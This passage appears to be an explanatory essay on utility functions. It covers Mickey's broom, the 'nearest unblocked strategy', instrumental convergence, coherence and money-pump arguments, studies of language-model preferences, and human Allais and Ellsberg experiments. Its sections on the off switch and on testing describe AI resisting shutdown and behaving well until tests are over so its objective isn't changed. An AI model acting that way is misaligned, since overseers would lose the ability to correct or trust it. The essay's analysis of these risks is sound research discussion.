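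If the score were instead one point per bucket, ten buckets would score 10 and a thousand would score 1,000. Anyone who read the function could see that the broom could always raise its score by adding another bucket, so the excess would be part of the goal. With the 1-or-0 score, a thousand buckets score no higher than one full cauldron, and the excess comes from maximising the probability of success. As Soares writes in *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, a 99.99% chance of a full cauldron has a higher expected utility than a 99.9% chance.

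A machine with a limited main goal can still have an unlimited one in some part of its program. Soares gives the example of a routine that tries to make the system's memory use as efficient as possible. Because no level of efficiency counts as enough, the routine could cause trouble even if the main goal were safe.

### What a small cost changes

In the calculation so far, effort costs the broom nothing. Suppose Mickey subtracts 0.001 for each extra bucket:

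| Extra buckets | Probability that the cauldron is full | Gain from the last bucket | Gain after the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |
| 3 | 0.99875 | 0.00125 | 0.00025 |
| 4 | 0.999375 | 0.000625 | −0.000375 |

The broom now stops after three extra buckets, because a fourth would lower its expected utility. It still maximises its objective, and it still assigns some probability to the cauldron not being full.

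Mickey could instead include the penalty of 10 for a flood in the objective. If each extra bucket has a 1% chance of causing a flood, its expected penalty is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. That is twenty times the 0.005 gained from the first extra bucket, so the broom adds no extra buckets.

So the broom overflows the cauldron only if its function puts little or no penalty on effort and side effects. The danger comes from combining a maximiser with an incomplete function, not from maximising itself. A broom that maximised a complete and correct version of Mickey's function, with accurate probabilities, would do the best that anyone could do for him. The argument is therefore only as strong as the case that written functions will be incomplete in ways that matter.

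There is a good case for this view, because each repair adds another term that Mickey has to get right. The flood penalty works only if the broom estimates the risk correctly. If it estimates a 0.01% chance that an extra bucket will cause a flood, when the true chance is 1%, it calculates an expected penalty of 0.001 per bucket and adds three extra buckets.

A penalty can also be too large. If filling the cauldron carries a 1% risk of a flood, a penalty of 100 for flooding lowers the expected score by 1. That outweighs the expected gain of 0.99, so the broom leaves the cauldron empty. The extreme case is Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. A robot that followed it strictly might stop people from crossing the street, just as the robot that must never kill might refuse to drive out for coffee.

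The penalty per bucket has a different weakness because it applies only to buckets. After three extra buckets, the broom still assigns a probability of 0.00125 to the cauldron not being full. It will take any unpenalised action that lowers this probability, such as guarding the cauldron all night or building a second broom whose buckets don't count towards the penalty. In the film, Mickey attacks the broom and soon faces a crowd of them. Yudkowsky interprets the extra brooms as insurance that the cauldron will stay full even if something happens to one of them.

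Yudkowsky calls this pattern the "nearest unblocked strategy". He imagines programmers who build an AI system to make people smile. At first it can only do so by making them happy. After an upgrade it considers injecting people with heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for giving people drugs. After another upgrade it looks for a way to make people's brains produce large amounts of their own opiates. The penalty doesn't cover these, so the plan that now scores highest is the one most like the plan the programmers ruled out.

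This story shows how patches can fail, but it doesn't show how often they will. Mickey could do better with a broader term, such as a penalty on all effort or on every change to the world. He could also change how the broom chooses, so that it accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. Each proposal has its own difficulties.

### What happens to the variables left out

In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell writes that a system optimising a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, will often set the rest to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, they may strongly dislike the result. Russell compares this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for rather than what he wanted.

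Omitted variables go to extremes because they can usually be traded for something in the objective. Suppose a self-driving car's only objective is a short journey. A 100-kilometre trip takes 60 minutes at 100 kilometres an hour and 30 minutes at 200. Every increase in speed saves some time, so the car drives as fast as its engine allows. Fuel use, the passengers' fear and the danger to pedestrians all rise to the levels that top speed produces. The radio's volume will probably stay where it was, because changing it saves no time, so Russell is right to say only that omitted variables "often" go to extremes.

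The same thing happens in *Edge instantiation*'s example of a machine that maximises the number of smiles. If the amount of material is fixed, halving the size of each smile doubles how many there can be, so the highest score goes to the smallest possible smiles, which are nothing like the ones the designers had in mind. A clearer definition of a smile would not be enough if it still left the size open. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves, under certain assumptions, that leaving things people value out of an objective can make the outcome worse without limit.

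These machines all try to make some quantity as large or as small as possible. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* asks whether Russell's point also holds for a machine with a modest target, such as a factory that should make 15 widgets. Let w be the number it makes, and let its score be −(w − 15)². The expected score is then

−(variance of w) − (average of w − 15)².

The factory can bring the second term to zero through ordinary management, but it scores higher if its output also varies less. Suppose that under ordinary management it makes 12 or 18 widgets with equal probability. The average is 15 and the variance is 9, so the expected score is −9. If it takes control of its suppliers and builds spare capacity, it makes 14 or 16, and the expected score rises to −1. Taking over its suppliers therefore improves the factory's score, even though its target is only an ordinary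 number of widgets.

The post suggests that the machine could even remove people who might get in its way. The numbers don't rule that out, but they limit the machine's gain. Perfect control would raise its score by 9 over ordinary management, so a term that subtracted 10 for taking over a supplier would outweigh the gain and prevent the takeover. As with the broom, the machine goes to extremes for a tiny improvement only if nothing in its function penalises them.

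### Resources and the off switch

Some steps help with almost any goal. Yudkowsky points out that whether you are going to Toronto or Tokyo, you begin by taking a taxi to the airport. Similarly, a machine that makes paperclips and one that makes diamonds would both benefit from more money, materials and computing power. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. The machine need not value money for its own sake.

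Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, applies the idea to a robot whose goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play chess if someone turns it off, so it should try to prevent anyone from doing so. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), from Omohundro's website, adds that the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors.

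Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has argued that machines will not have an instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell replies in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that a machine doesn't need the instinct, because it will avoid being switched off in order to achieve whatever objective it has. He has used the example of a robot that goes to a supermarket for milk. If one route is much safer than another, the robot takes the safer one because it can't fetch the milk if it is destroyed.

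The broom's arithmetic shows roughly how strong this reason is. Suppose there is a 5% chance that Mickey will switch the broom off before it has filled the cauldron, and that the broom can stop him without lowering its score. Stopping him then raises its expected score by about 0.05, ten times as much as the first extra bucket does. Once the cauldron looks full, the broom has far less to lose by being switched off. It sees only a 1% chance that the cauldron isn't full, so staying on can add at most 0.01.

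A machine with a small task therefore has only a weak reason to resist being switched off, and only if it can predict that Mickey will reach for the switch and can do something about it. A machine that gets a point for every paperclip has a much stronger reason, because each further day of work adds to its score. But even a weak reason is enough to make a machine resist if nothing in its objective counts against resisting. Mickey could subtract 0.1 whenever the broom interferes with the switch, but he would then have to define interference to include hiding, copying itself and talking him out of using the switch. Researchers have also tried to write functions that make a machine indifferent to its off switch, which turned out to be surprisingly hard.

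*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) traces this danger to what Russell calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. This model works in Go because the rules state the objective completely. Outside such settings, Russell thinks people have very little chance of specifying their objectives completely and correctly, and he proposes that machines should be uncertain about what people want.

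### Wouldn't an intelligent machine know what we meant?

Many people find these scenarios absurd because a machine clever enough to outwit everyone in the building would surely understand that "fill the cauldron" doesn't mean "flood the workshop". The psychologist Steven Pinker makes this objection in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, using the example of an AI system that floods a town because its goal is to maintain the water level behind a dam. Such a system, he says, would have to be brilliant enough to carry out extraordinary plans and yet cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings. Pinker argues that balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker intends are part of intelligence, not extras that engineers might forget to add.

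The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) agrees. He accepts that badly designed objectives cause nuisances, such as advertisements for a flight you have already bought. But he denies that a program could ever be smart enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing.

Russell replies to Brooks that the machine may understand perfectly well that it is causing problems for people, but that these problems are "none of its concern". If its best plan causes such problems, its objective must have left out something people value. The machine can predict that the workshop will flood and that Mickey will be furious, but neither prediction changes the score of any action.

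Soares explains this by separating the program's model of the world, which the broom uses to predict what will happen, from its objective, which it uses to compare predictions. A better model may include an excellent account of what Mickey meant by "full". The broom could use this account to predict when he will reach for the switch, but nothing in the program copies it into the objective.

People are in a similar position with respect to evolution. Natural selection favoured sexual desire because it led to children. Someone who correctly understands this does not usually stop using contraception, because knowing why she has a desire does not give her the aim of having as many descendants as possible.

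The reply convincingly rebuts the claim that intelligence alone would keep a machine from flooding the workshop. It also answers Pinker's point about conflicting goals, because a machine can balance only the goals it has, and the broom has only one. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* accepts that knowing what people mean differs from wanting to do it, but argues that the objection still suggests a promising approach that researchers have overlooked. If a machine already understands what people mean, its designers may be able to make that understanding part of its goal instead of writing the long list of penalties themselves.

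Developers train today's language models to respond to requests as people intend them, rather than giving them a function that is 1 for a full cauldron and 0 for an empty one. A user who asks such a model how to fill a cauldron will normally get instructions to stop when it is full. The broom is therefore a poor picture of how these systems acquire their goals. This doesn't refute Soares, who also thinks it hopeless to write down everything people value and wants systems to learn it.

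Soares gives several reasons why learning might not solve the problem. "Do what I mean" is an informal idea that nobody knows how to turn into exact code. A machine may do what people mean only because that is useful for some other goal, and stop when it finds a better way to reach that goal. Or it may learn a goal that matches people's intentions throughout training but differs from them in new situations.

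He also points out that mistakes about goals are harder to correct than mistakes about the world. If the broom wrongly believes that the cauldron is in the kitchen, it will fail to fill it and get a low score, which gives it a reason to correct the belief. But the broom can get a perfect score on the wrong objective, so it has no reason to correct the objective, and only someone outside the program, such as Mickey, can see that something is wrong.

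Pinker would reply that engineers develop technology gradually, test it before they use it and keep adjusting it for safety. He thinks it absurd to suppose that people clever enough to build such a machine would give it control of the world without first checking how it works. Russell objects that a culture of safety consists of people pointing out how things could fail, which is what he is doing, and that such a culture did not prevent the Chernobyl disaster.

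Yudkowsky worries that tests may not cover the situations that matter. A simple broom that can only leave the cauldron empty or fill it and stop would pass every test, because it ranks those two options the same way Mickey does. Engineers would learn little from this about what the broom would do after an upgrade that let it build other brooms. They could test it again after the upgrade, and they would probably notice the flood. But Yudkowsky also describes a machine that can predict what the testers are looking for. It would expect them to change its objective if they saw its plan, and that change would lead to a lower score on its current objective, so it would have a reason to behave well until the tests were over.

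## Whether capable agents must come to act as if they had a utility function

Some AI researchers expect capable systems to act as if they had a utility function even when nobody programs one into them. They argue that an agent whose choices fit no utility function will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, and that a sufficiently capable agent will not. If they are right, concerns about maximisers also apply to systems that nobody designed as maximisers.

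Much of the dispute is about completeness. Few people defend looped preferences like those of the job candidate who paid the dean. But the woman choosing between law and music has a preferential gap rather than a loop, and no utility function can represent that gap. Does it leave her worse off in a way that she would learn to avoid?

### The money pump for completeness

Chang suggested a money pump for such cases in 1997. Call law at $101,000 a year A, law at $100,000 A⁻, and music B. The woman prefers A to A⁻ and has a gap between B and each of them. She starts with a contract for A and knows that she may face two decisions, which decision theorists call nodes:

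1. At node 1, she can keep A, which ends the matter, or swap it for B. She prefers neither, so she may swap.
2. At node 2, she can keep B or swap it for A⁻. Again she prefers neither, so she may swap.

If she swaps twice, she ends up with A⁻ when she could have kept A, the same job with better pay. Someone indifferent between A and B would avoid this loss, because she would prefer B to A⁻ and refuse the second swap.

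However, the woman can refuse either swap without acting against her preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls such a pump non-forcing and notes that it is a poor way to exploit anyone, since someone in the woman's position may stop at B. But an agent that tossed a coin whenever it had no preference would make both swaps a quarter of the time, and a capable agent should be able to do better than that.

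### Thornley's rule

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in "There are no coherence theorems" that an agent can avoid dominated strategies while keeping gaps in its preferences. He reviewed the theorems that writers on AI safety cite and found none showing that an agent without a utility function must pursue dominated strategies. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey link axioms to utility functions and do not mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, in which a bookmaker profits from someone whose probabilities are inconsistent, are about beliefs, not preferences. Wald's complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences over outcomes are complete and transitive.

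A commenter replied that every theorem has assumptions, and proved a small theorem of the kind Thornley said was missing. If an agent has a price for every swap between two states of the world, and no series of swaps can drain its money, then its preferences contain no loops. Thornley accepted the proof but answered that an agent can avoid loops and still have no utility function. The proof also assumes that the agent can price every swap, which rules out gaps in its preferences.

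His own proposal is never to choose an option you rank below one you have already turned down. A woman who follows this rule may swap A for B, but she will not then take A⁻, because she has turned down A. She ends up with either A or B, neither of which is a loss.

The rule would be bad for her if it sometimes made her choose what she liked less. Thornley shows that it never does, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because she ranks it below X, but she ranks Z below Y. By transitivity, she also ranks Z below X. She would have foreseen that turning down X would leave her worse off, so she would have taken X and never faced this choice. The rule therefore only has to settle choices in which she has no preference.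 If she doesn't know which offers are coming, she may still lose out, but because she lacks information, not because of her preferences.

### Gustafsson's defence of completeness

Gustafsson has a simpler way out of the two-swap pump, which is to refuse the first swap. Swapping A for B can't lead to anything she prefers to A, and it might lead to A⁻. He then constructs a longer series in which this kind of caution costs her money. She again starts with law at $101,000, and accepting any offer ends the series:

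| Offer | What she gets if she accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | Law at $100,000 |
| 2 | Law at $99,000 |
| 3 | Music |
| 4 | Music with $1,000 a year less |

If she refuses all four, she keeps law at $101,000. She reasons backwards:

1. At the fourth offer, she has no preference between the worse-paid musical career and law at $101,000, so she might choose either.
2. At the third, refusing might leave her with the worse-paid musical career and can't lead to anything she prefers to music. Caution tells her to accept.
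3. At the second, refusing therefore means music. She has no preference between that and law at $99,000, so she might choose either.
4. At the first, refusing might leave her with law at $99,000 and can't lead to anything she prefers to law at $100,000. She accepts, and loses $1,000 a year that she could have kept.

Under Thornley's rule, she would not accept worse-paid music after refusing music, or law at $99,000 after refusing law at $100,000. So if she refuses the first offer, she will end up with either music or law at $101,000. Neither is worse than law at $100,000, and law at $101,000 is better, so the same caution now leads her to refuse.

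Gustafsson would object that the rule violates decision-tree separability, his principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. Once she has given up law at $101,000, she can no longer choose it, so by this principle it should not affect her choice between music and law at $100,000.

This objection is stronger against other ways of avoiding money pumps. The candidate with looped preferences could escape the dean only by turning down a job he preferred. The woman with a gap in her preferences never has to do that. She must choose between music and law somehow, and she loses nothing by letting her earlier decisions settle the choice. Even if Gustafsson is right that rationality requires complete preferences, it doesn't follow that capable agents will acquire them, because an agent that follows Thornley's rule avoids these losses and so has none to learn from.

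### Filling the gaps by agreement

John Wentworth once argued that agents with gaps need not follow dominated strategies. He changed his mind, and in *Why Not Subagents?* he and David Lorell argue that such agents gain by agreeing in advance to fill their gaps. They imagine sharing a pizza. They start with one topping, receive random offers of others, and switch only if both of them prefer the new one. These are three of the toppings:

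| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. John vetoes any switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any switch from anchovy to pepperoni. So they sometimes end up with mushroom when they could have reached pepperoni by switching to anchovy first.

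John and David could each give up a veto. Suppose that over 100 evenings John's concession would turn 10 mushroom pizzas into anchovy, while David's would turn 20 anchovy pizzas into pepperoni. That would be a bad deal for David, so they flip a coin each evening to decide whether David's concession applies. On average, 10 pizzas then change from mushroom to anchovy and 10 from anchovy to pepperoni, so the number of anchovy pizzas stays the same and 10 mushroom pizzas in effect become pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a similar agreement is available whenever an agent has this kind of gap in its preferences, and that only preferences a utility function can represent are therefore stable.

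Thornley replies that the gain comes from John and David's habit of vetoing switches without looking ahead. If they knew an offer of pepperoni would follow, they could accept anchovy to get it. Under a broader version of his rule, they would do this, because they would never follow one series of trades if another available series led to something they prefer. They would then get the pepperoni without filling the gap in their preferences.

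Wentworth answers that real agents rarely know which offers are coming. Thornley proposes that they treat the first switch as a gamble, with some probability that the second offer follows. If they don't realise that they could have had pepperoni, they also have no reason to change their preferences.

A designer or a training process could still fill the gaps for an agent that doesn't look ahead. Wentworth and Lorell mention this possibility themselves, and it may be the best version of their argument. But filling a gap doesn't always help. Suppose the woman chooses between law and music without looking ahead. In one situation, choosing music would later let her switch to better-paid law. In another, choosing law would later let her switch to better-paid music. If the two situations are equally likely and she chooses law with probability p, the chance that she misses an improvement on what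 she chose is

0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is. Making her always choose law, or always choose music, achieves nothing here. If the first situation had a probability of 0.6, making her always choose music would reduce the chance to 0.4, but teaching her to look ahead would reduce it to zero.

### Does the rule amount to having complete preferences?

Wentworth suspects that an agent with incomplete preferences would behave exactly like one with complete preferences, in which case it would hardly matter which kind capable systems became. In the discussion of *Invulnerable incomplete preferences*, Sami Petersen's formal treatment of decision rules for such agents, Wentworth objects that the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on acts as if its preferences were complete.

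Petersen replies that one choice reveals too little. If the woman is offered law, law with a raise, or music, she might take music one day and law with the raise another. If a utility function explained both choices, music and law with the raise would have to be equally good. She would then always choose music over law without the raise, but she sometimes chooses law without the raise.

The difference can appear within one series of trades. She could swap law for music, swap music back for law, and then refuse to swap law for better-paid music. Thornley's rule allows all three decisions, but no utility function does, because the first two swaps imply that law and music are equally good, which would make better-paid music better than law.

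So the rule does not make her act exactly like someone with complete preferences. But it can bring her closer to that if she never forgets a refusal. Once she has turned down law with a raise, she can never again take law without it, so she will behave as if she preferred music to the ordinary law job. Thornley accepts that an agent's choices could become complete in this way, though perhaps only after a very long time. This doesn't happen if refusals count only within one series of offers.

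Thornley also concedes that an agent has no obvious reason to protect the gaps in its preferences. Suppose someone offers to make the woman always prefer law to music. She would then choose law, which she does not now rank below music. Gaps could therefore disappear for reasons unrelated to money pumps.

This matters to Thornley because he hopes to use gaps in preferences to build AI agents that don't resist being switched off. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* describes agents with no preference between running for a short time and a long time, and it defines preferences entirely by what an agent does. Wentworth worries that such an agent might settle on a plan that involves the off switch and then stop its operators from interfering. Petersen agrees that gaps alone would not prevent this, but says Thornley's proposal includes further conditions.

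### Choosing between sealed envelopes

Uncertainty causes a different problem for people with gaps, which philosophers call opaque sweetening. Suppose a fair coin has decided which of two sealed envelopes holds the woman's law contract and which holds her music contract. Somebody then adds a $1,000 raise to whatever is in the left envelope:

| Coin | Left envelope | Right envelope |
|---|---|---|
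| Heads | Law with the raise | Music |
| Tails | Music with the raise | Law |

The left envelope seems the obvious choice, since it offers the same chances of law and music as the right one, with $1,000 more. But whether the coin landed heads or tails, she has no preference between the contents of the two envelopes. Doody (2019), in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, gives the name Never Worse Principle to the rule that if one option never does worse than another, you shouldn't prefer the other. The right envelope never does worse than the left, so by this rule she shouldn't prefer the left.

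Suppose a third envelope holds the same contract as the right envelope, but with the raise. She prefers it to the right envelope because it is better whichever way the coin landed. It also gives her the same chance of each contract as the left envelope does, so presumably she should rank those two equally. Transitivity then requires her to prefer the left envelope to the right, which the Never Worse Principle forbids.

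Doody argues that any plausible decision theory for people with gaps in their preferences will violate transitivity if it obeys this principle. He considers the money pump for transitivity more serious than the one for completeness. If he is right, someone who uses Thornley's rule to avoid the completeness pump may still be vulnerable to the transitivity pump.

She can avoid this by rejecting the principle. *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) recommends comparing the chances that each envelope offers instead of comparing their contents under heads and then under tails. A later paper that Gustafsson co-wrote reaches the same conclusion. The two utility functions that represented the woman's preferences earlier also support it. Both give the left envelope an expected utility of 0.51 and the right one 0.50, so she prefers the left. Her preferences remain transitive and still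 contain a gap.

Under this solution, she oddly prefers the left envelope now, although she knows that she would lose this preference if she learned how the coin had landed. But this doesn't leave her worse off. Opaque sweetening therefore limits how an agent with gaps can deal with uncertainty, but it doesn't show that the agent must fill them.

### Utility functions fitted to language models

Researchers can check whether the choices of existing AI systems fit a utility function. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models on 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They presented the outcomes in both orders and usually asked each question ten times.

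They then fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome x an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ². The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. If such a model correctly predicts choices that the researchers held back when fitting it, a single scale explains most of the answers.

The fit improved as the language models became more capable. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a loop, whereas coin tosses would produce loops in 25%. Mazeika and colleagues also compared the utility of a lottery, fitted from the model's choices, with its expected utility, which is the average utility of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The difference shrank as models became more capable. In some lotteries, the model had to estimate the probabilities itself, such as each candidate's chance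 of winning the 2028 US presidential election. For these, the correlation between the difference and the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was −0.68.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers could predict the fitted utilities from the models' internal activity. This suggests that the models store something like a ranking, but it doesn't show that they use it to choose.

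These results are good evidence that the larger models gave consistent answers to this kind of question, but weaker evidence that the models' preferences are complete. Mazeika and colleagues used decisiveness as a stand-in for completeness, but someone who is indifferent between many options is indecisive and still has complete preferences. The models also had to answer "A" or "B", so they could not answer that two options were incomparable.

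The statistical model can also hide a gap in someone's preferences. Suppose law has an average utility of 100 at a salary of $100,000 and 101 at $101,000, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both cases, while music has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The formula then predicts that the woman will almost always choose law with the raise over law without it, but will choose law over music 50% of the time without the raise and 54% with it. This resembles the pattern that Benavoli and colleagues derived for forced choices between incomparable options, yet the fitted model would represent her as having one utility function, with a lot of noise in how she values music.

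The order of the options can also affect the answers. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often picked "A" whichever outcome that was, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often picked "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, because the utility model fit better when such answers were counted as 50–50. But averaging would also improve the fit if the habit were a meaningless bias, and a 50–50 result could equally come from a gap in the language model's preferences. *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs and Measuring their Alignment* (2025) warns that language models' choices may not be rational without special precautions, because they depend on the wording of the instructions and the order of the options.

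Wording seems to have been a smaller problem in *Utility Engineering*. The fitted utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed similar when the researchers changed the language, the punctuation, the phrasing of the question or the labels of the options.

The trend also doesn't show that capable systems become consistent in order to avoid losses, because none of the experiments used a money pump. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' utilities also became more alike, and they suspect this is because the models learned from similar text. A model could likewise become more consistent by learning to imitate people's judgements more accurately.

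### Newer models and other kinds of question

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the forced-choice test on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were policies and numbers of lives saved among different nationalities, religions and animal species. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every model and type of outcome.

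They then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome each was written for. The judges preferred the entry written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

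The models could have written better entries. When the prompt urged them to make an effort, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, with a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. The models also took the sponsor into account, since they wrote worse entries when it would fund something harmful. So a utility function can predict what a model says it prefers and still fail to predict how hard it works. However, the experiment didn't include the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In a study that Zhou and Ackerman cite, models' preferences did match their advice about donations and their refusals.

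Consistency also seems to depend on asking the same kind of question each time. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked for prices in two ways. They asked how much the person would pay for a given flight, flat or hotel room, and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the person indifferent between it and another. If the person would pay $200 for one room and $150 for another, and both have the same listed price, the second answer should be $50. They found large disagreements between the two kinds of answer, even after averaging over repeated questions.

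Their test is stricter than the forced-choice test because it requires dollar amounts to be consistent, not just rankings. It also assumes each dollar is worth the same to the person, and it measures the models' judgements about someone else's preferences, not their own. But an AI agent that shopped for a user based on such answers could lose the user's money. Suppose it values two rooms at $200 and $150 but would pay $80 to swap the cheaper room for the better one. A dealer could charge it $80 for the swap, buy the better room from it for $200 and sell it the cheaper one again for $150. The user would be back with the cheaper room and have $30 less.

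## Whether people's choices fit a utility function

Researchers tested whether people's choices fit a utility function long before they tested language models. Each axiom of utility theory rules out certain combinations of choices, so an experimenter can offer people those choices and count how many make a combination the axiom rules out. People violate some axioms much more often than others.

### Independence and the Allais paradox

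In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known test of independence. It consists of two choices, one between A and B and one between C and D:

| Option | Prizes |
|---|---|
| A | 100 million francs for certain |
| B | 10% chance of 500 million, 89% chance of 100 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| C | 11% chance of 100 million, otherwise nothing |
| D | 10% chance of 500 million, otherwise nothing |

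Many people choose A, because they would hate to miss a certain fortune. The same people often choose D, because a 10% chance feels much like an 11% chance and the prize is five times as large. No utility function fits both choices. If a person ranks lotteries by expected utility, choosing A over B means that

u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0).

Subtracting 0.89u(100) from both sides gives

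0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0).

Choosing D over C means that

0.10u(500) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides gives

0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(100).

This contradicts the result for A and B, whatever the three utilities are. A strong dislike of risk doesn't remove the contradiction, because a utility function can represent that dislike only through those three numbers.

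The woman in Yudkowsky's switch example preferred a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. When a coin toss halved both probabilities, she preferred a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Economists call this reversal the common-ratio effect because both probabilities shrink in the same proportion.

Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, counted how often these patterns appear in experiments. In 46.9% of 81 versions of Allais's experiment, his pattern was significantly more common than the reverse, which is choosing B and C. There was no clear difference in 33.3%, and the reverse was more common in 19.8%. The common-ratio effect appeared in 59.4% of 143 versions and its reverse in 10.5%.

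Whether people's choices fit expected utility depends a great deal on the experiment's design. When the economist John Conlisk gave 236 people Allais's choices with large imaginary prizes, 44% chose A and D and 7% chose B and C, both of which violate expected utility. When he described the same choices to 212 other people as a series of steps, 11% chose A and D and 17% chose B and C. In a laboratory experiment with small real prizes, 92% of 74 people made choices that fit expected utility. *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, by Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, lists all of these results.

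The pattern of choices also depends on how the probability is split. Moving from A to B takes 11 percentage points of probability from the middle prize and gives 10 to the top prize and one to winning nothing. When experimenters divide the probability evenly, the reverse of Allais's pattern is often more common. In one such experiment with 156 people, 44% showed the reverse pattern and 6% showed Allais's.

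Blavatskyy and colleagues conclude that the Allais paradox is fragile. This is fair for Allais's particular pattern, but it only partly supports expected utility, because choosing B and C violates independence just as choosing A and D does.

### How much of this is noise?

People often answer the same question differently a few minutes later, and this can make someone who maximises expected utility seem to violate independence. Suppose a man's expected utility is 1 for a certain $3,000 and 0.9 for an 80% chance of $4,000. Dividing both probabilities by four reduces the expected utilities to 0.25 and 0.225. The difference falls from 0.1 to 0.025, so a random error is more likely to reverse his choice.

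If his errors in comparing two options have a standard deviation of 0.1, he chooses the $3,000 prize 84% of the time at the original probabilities and 60% of the time at the smaller ones. So he will show the common-ratio effect about 34% of the time and its reverse about 10% of the time, even though his utility function stays the same.

*Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) tried to avoid this problem by asking 900 participants for valuations, such as how large a risky prize would have to be to match a guaranteed one. It found no systematic preference behind the common-ratio effect.

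Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that noise can distort valuations too. They count an experiment as showing the effect only if most choices favour the certain prize and most favour the larger prize once the probabilities shrink. The man with random errors doesn't meet this condition, because he chooses the $3,000 prize more than half the time in both cases. Even by this stricter standard, 41% of the 143 experiments show the effect, and 7% show its reverse. So noise probably explains some of the violations but not all.

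Most of these experiments used probabilities and prizes close to the original ones. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (2026), McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues tested 20 combinations of probabilities on 2,102 people. Near the original probabilities, they found both of Allais's effects. Across much of the remaining range, they found a modest common-ratio effect, but choices like those between A, B, C and D showed the reverse of Allais's pattern.

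They also found that many people prefer a mixture of two options to either option alone. For example, one option might be $27 for certain and the other a 90% chance of $35, while the mixture gives the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. The mixture's expected utility always lies between those of its two parts, so someone who maximises expected utility never prefers it to both. McGranaghan and colleagues point out that this combination of results fits neither expected utility nor its leading rivals. People also differ, with the most common combination of the three effects accounting for only 15% of observations.

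### Bets with unknown probabilities

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a problem for Savage's theory, in which people supply their own probabilities. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You draw one ball. Would you rather win $100 if it is red, or if it is black? Would you rather win $100 if it is red or yellow, or if it is black or yellow?

Many people bet on red in the first case and on black or yellow in the second, because they know the chances of winning those bets are 1/3 and 2/3. If they maximise expected utility, betting on red means that

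P(red) > P(black),

while betting on black or yellow means that

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow).

Subtracting P(yellow) leaves P(black) > P(red), so no set of probabilities fits both bets. The size of the prize and the shape of the utility function make no difference.

A set of probabilities can explain the choices if people judge each bet by its worst case. The chance of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3, so the lowest chance of winning is 0 for a bet on black and 1/3 for a bet on red. It is 1/3 for a bet on red or yellow and 2/3 for a bet on black or yellow. This rule still uses a utility function for money, but it no longer judges each bet by a single average utility.

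### Do people's preferences form loops?

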